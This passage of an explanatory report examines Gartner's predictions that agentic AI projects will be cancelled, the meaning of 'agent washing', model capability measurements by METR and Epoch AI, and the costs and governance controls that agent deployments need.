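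Chappidi and Singh, whose survey and incident cases appeared in the discussion of bias, don't estimate a rate either. They sort the reasons for dropping AI systems into six categories: ethics, feedback from the people affected, technical development, law, resources and the organisation itself. The categories overlap, and the reason an organisation gives may not be the only one. Critics of Stanford's language model Alpaca worried about misinformation, but the university spokesperson who explained its withdrawal mentioned only the cost of running it. Managers surveyed about why they stopped a project may also give only some of the reasons.

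### When abandonment is a failure

An abandoned project is not necessarily a failure, because companies run trials so that they can stop the ideas that don't work. Gartner predicted that projects would be abandoned, but the title of its later page refers to projects that "fail". S&P Global likewise presents the answers to its question on abandonment as "project failure rates".

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company tries out ten ideas at $100,000 each. Fully building one costs $4 million. Three would bring in $6 million each and the other seven $1 million each, and the trials show which are which.

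| What the company does | Abandonment rate | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Builds all ten anyway | 0% | Loses $16 million |
| Stops the seven weak ones after the trial | 70% | Gains $5 million |
| Stops the seven after spending another $2 million on each | 70% | Loses $9 million |

The company that abandons nothing does worst. The same 70% can accompany either a profit or a heavy loss, depending on how much a company has spent by the time it stops.

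A 2026 Gartner survey gives some support to stopping projects early. Its "high performers", which constantly track the returns on AI and regularly discontinue weak projects or move money away from them, reported positive returns on 81% of their AI initiatives. Low performers did not know the return on 29% of theirs. But part of the high performers' advantage may come from dropping losing projects, which raises the success rate among those that remain. A company with five profitable projects out of ten has a success rate of 50%, which rises to 83% if it drops four of the losing ones. Gartner doesn't specify whether the 81% includes discontinued projects.

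Abandonment can also rise because companies are trying more projects. Between S&P Global's two surveys, organisations investing in AI both launched and dropped more projects. The share of them using generative AI rose from 41% to 60%, well above the 47% they had forecast.

Abandoning a project is wasteful when the company could have found the problem much earlier. One practitioner in Chappidi and Singh's survey had worked on a system to identify fraudulent users of cryptocurrency. The team had trouble labelling its data and had no reliable record of which users were fraudulent, but it gave up only after it had started training models. Spending an hour at the start on how to check the system's answers might have saved most of that work.

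Other projects end because the organisation finds a better way to do the same thing. In three of the survey's cases, including one where a team was building its own language model, the organisation realised that outsourcing would be cheaper or easier. A count of abandoned projects would include all three, even if the employees ended up with a better tool.

An abandonment rate doesn't count projects that go ahead when they shouldn't. Another respondent had warned a client that a system for extracting details from leases might make things up, but the client wanted AI and went ahead.

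Some projects also produce good results that nobody uses. In McClure and Gerdau's example, General Motors used design software to create a seat bracket that was 20% stronger and 40% lighter than the old one. It never went into production because the company's suppliers worked with stamped steel and couldn't make the new shape. General Motors could have asked the suppliers before it started, although it may have considered the experiment worth its cost anyway.

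## The 2025 prediction that over 40% of agentic AI projects would be cancelled, and agent washing

On 25 June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that organisations would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. It expected the cancellations to result from escalating costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Gartner had listed the same three causes, along with poor data quality, in its generative AI prediction a year earlier. The press release again included no method for the percentage.

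The 2024 prediction covered only projects that had finished a proof of concept. This one has no such limit and could also cover systems already in production. Gartner probably meant mainly trials, because its analyst Anushree Verma described most agentic projects at the time as early experiments or proofs of concept that were "mostly driven by hype". She warned that the hype could hide the real cost of running agents at scale and stall projects before production.

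It is also unclear whether the prediction covers only the projects under way in June 2025 or also those started before the end of 2027. Suppose companies had 1,000 projects under way in June 2025 and cancel 450 of them by the end of 2027, a rate of 45%. If they also start 4,000 projects in that period and cancel 800 of them, the overall rate is 25%. The newer projects lower the rate partly because they have had less time to go wrong.

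Some journalists changed the claim straight away. A story in the Cyprus Mail left out risk controls as a cause. The National CIO Review's *Gartner Predicts Most Agentic AI Projects Will Fail by 2027* changed "over 40%" to "most", which means more than half, and "canceled" to "fail". RCR Wireless, a telecoms news site, also wrote "fail" but kept the percentage. Its example was the payments company Klarna, which had used AI for customer service, found the work to be of "lower quality" and gone back to hiring people. That may not be a cancellation, since a company can hire more staff and keep the AI running.

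### A poll about investment

The only survey result in Gartner's release comes from a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees. In the poll, 19% said their organisation had made significant investments in agentic AI, 42% conservative investments and 8% no investments. The other 31% were waiting to see or unsure.

This poll can't support an estimate of cancellations, because respondents didn't report how many projects their organisations had started or stopped, and many of the projects had hardly begun in January 2025. It measures interest in agents, but not well. People who attend a technology company's webinar are probably keener on technology than most managers, several may work for the same organisation, and each had to decide what "conservative" meant.

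### The optimistic forecasts

Gartner was more hopeful about the longer term. In the same release it predicted that by 2028 agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions on their own, up from none in 2024, and that 33% of business software applications would include agentic AI, up from less than 1%. These forecasts are compatible with the predicted cancellations, because a company can cancel four of its ten projects and run the other six for years. It may also get agents without starting a project, when a supplier adds them to software it already uses.

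The 15% figure will be very hard to check because there is no standard way to count decisions. Paying a refund could count as one decision or ten.

Two months later, Gartner (2025) went further than its 33% forecast and predicted that 40% of business applications would have task-specific agents by the end of 2026. The two forecasts are consistent only if "agentic AI" is a stricter standard than "task-specific agents", yet Gartner described task-specific agents as able to perform complex tasks from start to finish. The second release also gives the figure both as 40% and as "up to 40%", which any lower result would satisfy.

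Gartner (2026) has since forecast that spending on agent software will rise from $86.4 billion in 2025 to $206.5 billion in 2026 and $376.3 billion in 2027. It therefore expects companies to more than quadruple their spending over roughly the same period in which it predicts they will cancel over 40% of their agentic AI projects.

### What agent washing means

Gartner blamed vendors for part of the hype and accused many of them of "agent washing", which it defined as rebranding existing products, such as AI assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation, "without substantial agentic capabilities". Robotic process automation is software that follows a fixed script, for example to copy figures from one system to another.

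A refund shows the difference between these products. Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a lamp arrived broken, and the card used to buy it has since expired.

A chatbot finds the returns policy, explains it and links to a form. An employee does the rest.

Scripted automation can pay the refund, but only by following rules that someone wrote in advance. For example, if the order is less than 30 days old and cost under $100, the script sends the money back to the original card. The script has no rule for an expired card, so if the card has expired, the payment fails and the case goes to an employee.

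An agent receives a goal, such as settling the complaint within the shop's policy, and chooses the steps itself. It looks up the order, asks for a photo of the damage and checks whether the photo matches the complaint. It finds that the card has expired, offers a bank transfer, makes the payment and confirms that it has gone through. If the transfer fails, it tries something else.

A vendor could also put a chatbot in front of the script. In a simple case, the customer would have a conversation and get a refund, just as with an agent. To tell the two apart, a buyer has to try awkward cases like the expired card, which a sales demonstration is unlikely to include.

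Verma recommended agents where someone has to make a decision, automation for routine work and assistants for looking things up. If 95 of every 100 refunds fit the script, the shop can automate those cheaply and predictably and needs an agent only for the other five, if at all.

### The 130 real vendors

Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the "thousands" of agentic AI vendors were real. That would be 6.5% of 2,000 vendors or 1.3% of 10,000. The release doesn't list the 130 or give a test for what makes a vendor real, so buyers can't use the estimate and vendors can't dispute it. The count depends heavily on how many abilities qualify as "substantial". It also covers vendors rather than products, and one company can sell both a real agent and relabelled chatbots.

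Gartner's own use of the word "agent" has changed since then. In August 2025 it described calling an AI assistant an agent as the most common misconception in the field, and gave the name "agentwashing" to this misunderstanding rather than to a sales tactic. In May 2026, Gartner (2026) sorted agents into four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reads data, for example to summarise a document | Use the result |
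| Advise | Drafts or recommends | Review everything and act themselves |
| Act with approval | Takes actions | Approve each action first |
| Act autonomously | Takes actions within set limits | Review exceptions, logs and overall results |

The first two levels of the 2026 table look much like the assistants of 2025. Advertising a document summariser as an agent would have been agent washing under the 2025 definition, but the same product would count as an "observe" agent under the 2026 table.

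Survey estimates of how many organisations use agents also depend heavily on how "agent" is defined. In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers responsible for business applications. About 75% were piloting, deploying or had deployed some form of agent, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones.

There is some evidence that vendors promise too much. Gartner (2025) found that 45% of marketing technology leaders thought vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance. Agent washing would produce this result, but so would real agents in companies that weren't ready for them. Half of the respondents said their organisation lacked the technology and data that agents need.

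### How relabelled products affect the cancellation rate

If many "agentic" projects use relabelled products, the cancellation rate is weak evidence about real agents. Suppose companies run 100 such projects, 60 with relabelled products and 40 with real agents. They cancel 36 of the 60 and 10 of the 40. The overall cancellation rate is 46%, so Gartner's prediction has come true even though three quarters of the projects with real agents survived.

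More generally, if *w* is the share of projects that use relabelled products, then:

overall rate = *w* × (rate for relabelled products) + (1 − *w*) × (rate for real agents)

With *w* at 60% and an overall cancellation rate of 40%, the rate for real agents could be anything from 0% to 100%. Finding it would require knowing which projects used real agents, and Gartner hasn't published a test for that.

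Relabelling could also lower the overall cancellation rate. A chatbot that a vendor sells as an agent may be cheap and fairly harmless, so a company might keep it for years while dropping a real agent that its lawyers refuse to approve.

Verma added that many uses presented as agentic don't need an agent, so some cancellations may only mean that a company has replaced an agent with a script.

### Whether the models were good enough

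Verma also argued that the models of the time lacked the "maturity and agency" to achieve complex business goals on their own or to follow nuanced instructions over time. This was a fair description in June 2025, but models have improved a great deal since.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, which is more than three working days, and a doubling about every 3.6 months. METR added harder tasks between the two measurements, but the improvement is far too large for the change in tests to explain.

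An agent that succeeds half the time is very useful when a computer can check the result, because the agent can try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 87.5% of the time. But if only a person can judge the work, someone has to read all of it, including the half that is wrong.

METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and the 27-hour figure applies to those with checkable answers. Models did worse when the work needed judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

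The research institute Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standard it expects of employees. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65% for the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A few weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for their successors. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models in the second test met the employee standard on any task. They reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

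Verma's premise is therefore out of date for some work, but not all. A refund takes an employee a few minutes, and the shop can check most of the result automatically, so the length of the task is no longer much of an obstacle, though METR's software tasks don't include customers who lie about damage. To reduce returns without annoying customers, the agent has to decide what to investigate and which findings matter, and Epoch's results suggest that the best models are still worse at that than a good employee.

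### What better models leave unsolved

Verma attributed most agentic products' lack of value to weak models, which Gartner did not list among its three causes of cancellation. Better models help directly with the lack of value, but they help less with cost and risk control.

The shop's agent handles 10,000 refunds a month. The model costs $0.20 per refund, or $2,000 a month. An employee earning $30 an hour spends two minutes checking each refund, which costs another $10,000.

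| Change | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| None | $12,000 |
| The model becomes ten times cheaper | $10,200 |
| Staff check only one refund in ten | $3,000 |

Checking less saves 75%, compared with 15% from using the cheaper model. But the shop can check less only if it trusts the agent and can limit the damage from mistakes. A better model makes checking less more reasonable, but somebody still has to set a maximum refund, keep a record of what the agent did and be able to stop it. Without those controls, the shop keeps paying people to check everything, and the agent may never be worth its price.

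Gartner makes a similar argument about access in a May 2026 release. It distinguishes between an agent's ability to act and the systems it may use, and warns that employees who must approve every action can get tired and stop checking carefully. A more capable agent may make this worse, because people tend to pay less attention when an agent is nearly always right.

Many companies don't have such controls yet. Huxiu's *2027年最重要的AI趋势* (2026) cites a Deloitte survey of 3,235 leaders in which only 21% of organisations had mature governance for agents, although 74% expected to make at least moderate use of agents by 2027.

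Costs are also hard to predict. Gartner's *CIO Planning for 2027* (2026) reports that 51% of chief information officers and other technology executives expect AI to raise the total cost of their technology over its lifetime, while only 13% have had significant value from AI tools so far. They expect funding for agentic AI to grow by 31.8% on average, while their budgets grow by only 3.7%. In another Gartner survey, about 11% of respondents didn't know what their own function spent on AI in 2025, so they can't tell whether it is worth the money.

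Better models can also cause cancellations. A company that has spent a year building its own refund agent may drop it when a supplier releases a better one.

### Where the prediction stands before its deadline

In August 2026, Gartner analyst Hayashi repeated the prediction at a conference in Japan and gave the same three causes, according to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026). (The headline drops the "over" from "over 40%".) Hayashi warned that vendors were moving from fixed fees to charging by use, which could lead to unexpectedly high bills. He compared agents to a car whose engine and accelerator keep improving while the steering and brakes lag behind. He advised using agents only where the return is reliable and the company can accept the consequences of a malfunction, and keeping them in an isolated environment with the data backed up.

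Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* states that only 17% of organisations have deployed agents. People quote this figure most often for the use of agents in 2026, and Huxiu still gave it as current in October 2026. But it comes from the "2026" edition of a survey of 2,501 technology executives, which Gartner (2025) conducted in May and June 2025, around the time it made the cancellation prediction. In the 2027 edition, which Gartner reported in August 2026, 37% had deployed agents and another 34% planned to within a year.

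The share has more than doubled, but companies seem to be behind their own plans. In the earlier survey, 64% of executives planned to deploy agents within 24 months. If the surveys were a year apart and companies had carried out half of those plans by the later one, the share would have been about 49%. This comparison is rough because the two samples may differ and plans are rarely spread evenly over time.

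Other surveys give very different figures. OODA Loop's *Agentic AI poised for progress in 2026* mentions a PwC survey in which 79% of companies had adopted agents "in some capacity". McKinsey's 2026 survey, cited by Huxiu, found that about a fifth of organisations, and 40% of those with revenue above $1 billion, were scaling agents up.

None of these surveys counts cancelled agentic projects. A company that has deployed one agent is part of the 37% even if it has cancelled nine others. Hale's figure for abandoned AI projects doesn't show how many were cancelled either, because it isn't limited to agents.

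Gartner has since made two more predictions about companies abandoning agents, and readers could easily mistake either for an update of the original.

| Gartner's prediction | What it counts | Event | Share | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Agentic AI projects | Cancellation | Over 40% | End of 2027 |
| May 2026 | Enterprises | Demoting or decommissioning autonomous agents because of governance gaps found after incidents in production | 40% | "By 2027" |
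| September 2026 | Enterprises | Abandoning agents built by vendors' engineers | 70% | "By 2028" |

The May prediction is about companies as a whole. A company with 20 agents may count towards it after taking away one agent's right to act without approval, even if the company hasn't cancelled anything.

The September prediction is about "forward-deployed engineering" (FDE), in which a vendor's engineers work inside the customer's organisation to build a system. *Three-phase solution to avoid agentic AI FDE catastrophe* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Gartner expects 70% of enterprises to abandon agents built this way because costs soar and the enterprises can't develop the agents further on their own. Gartner presumably means 70% of the enterprises that use such engineers, since many never will. Gartner also warns of "FDE washing", where vendors relabel ordinary consulting as FDE. A better model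 wouldn't fix these problems, because they come from contracts and a lack of in-house skills.

Gartner now also advises companies to require every AI investment to show business value within 90 days or face termination. Companies that follow this advice will cancel more projects before the end of 2027, probably including some that would have paid off later.
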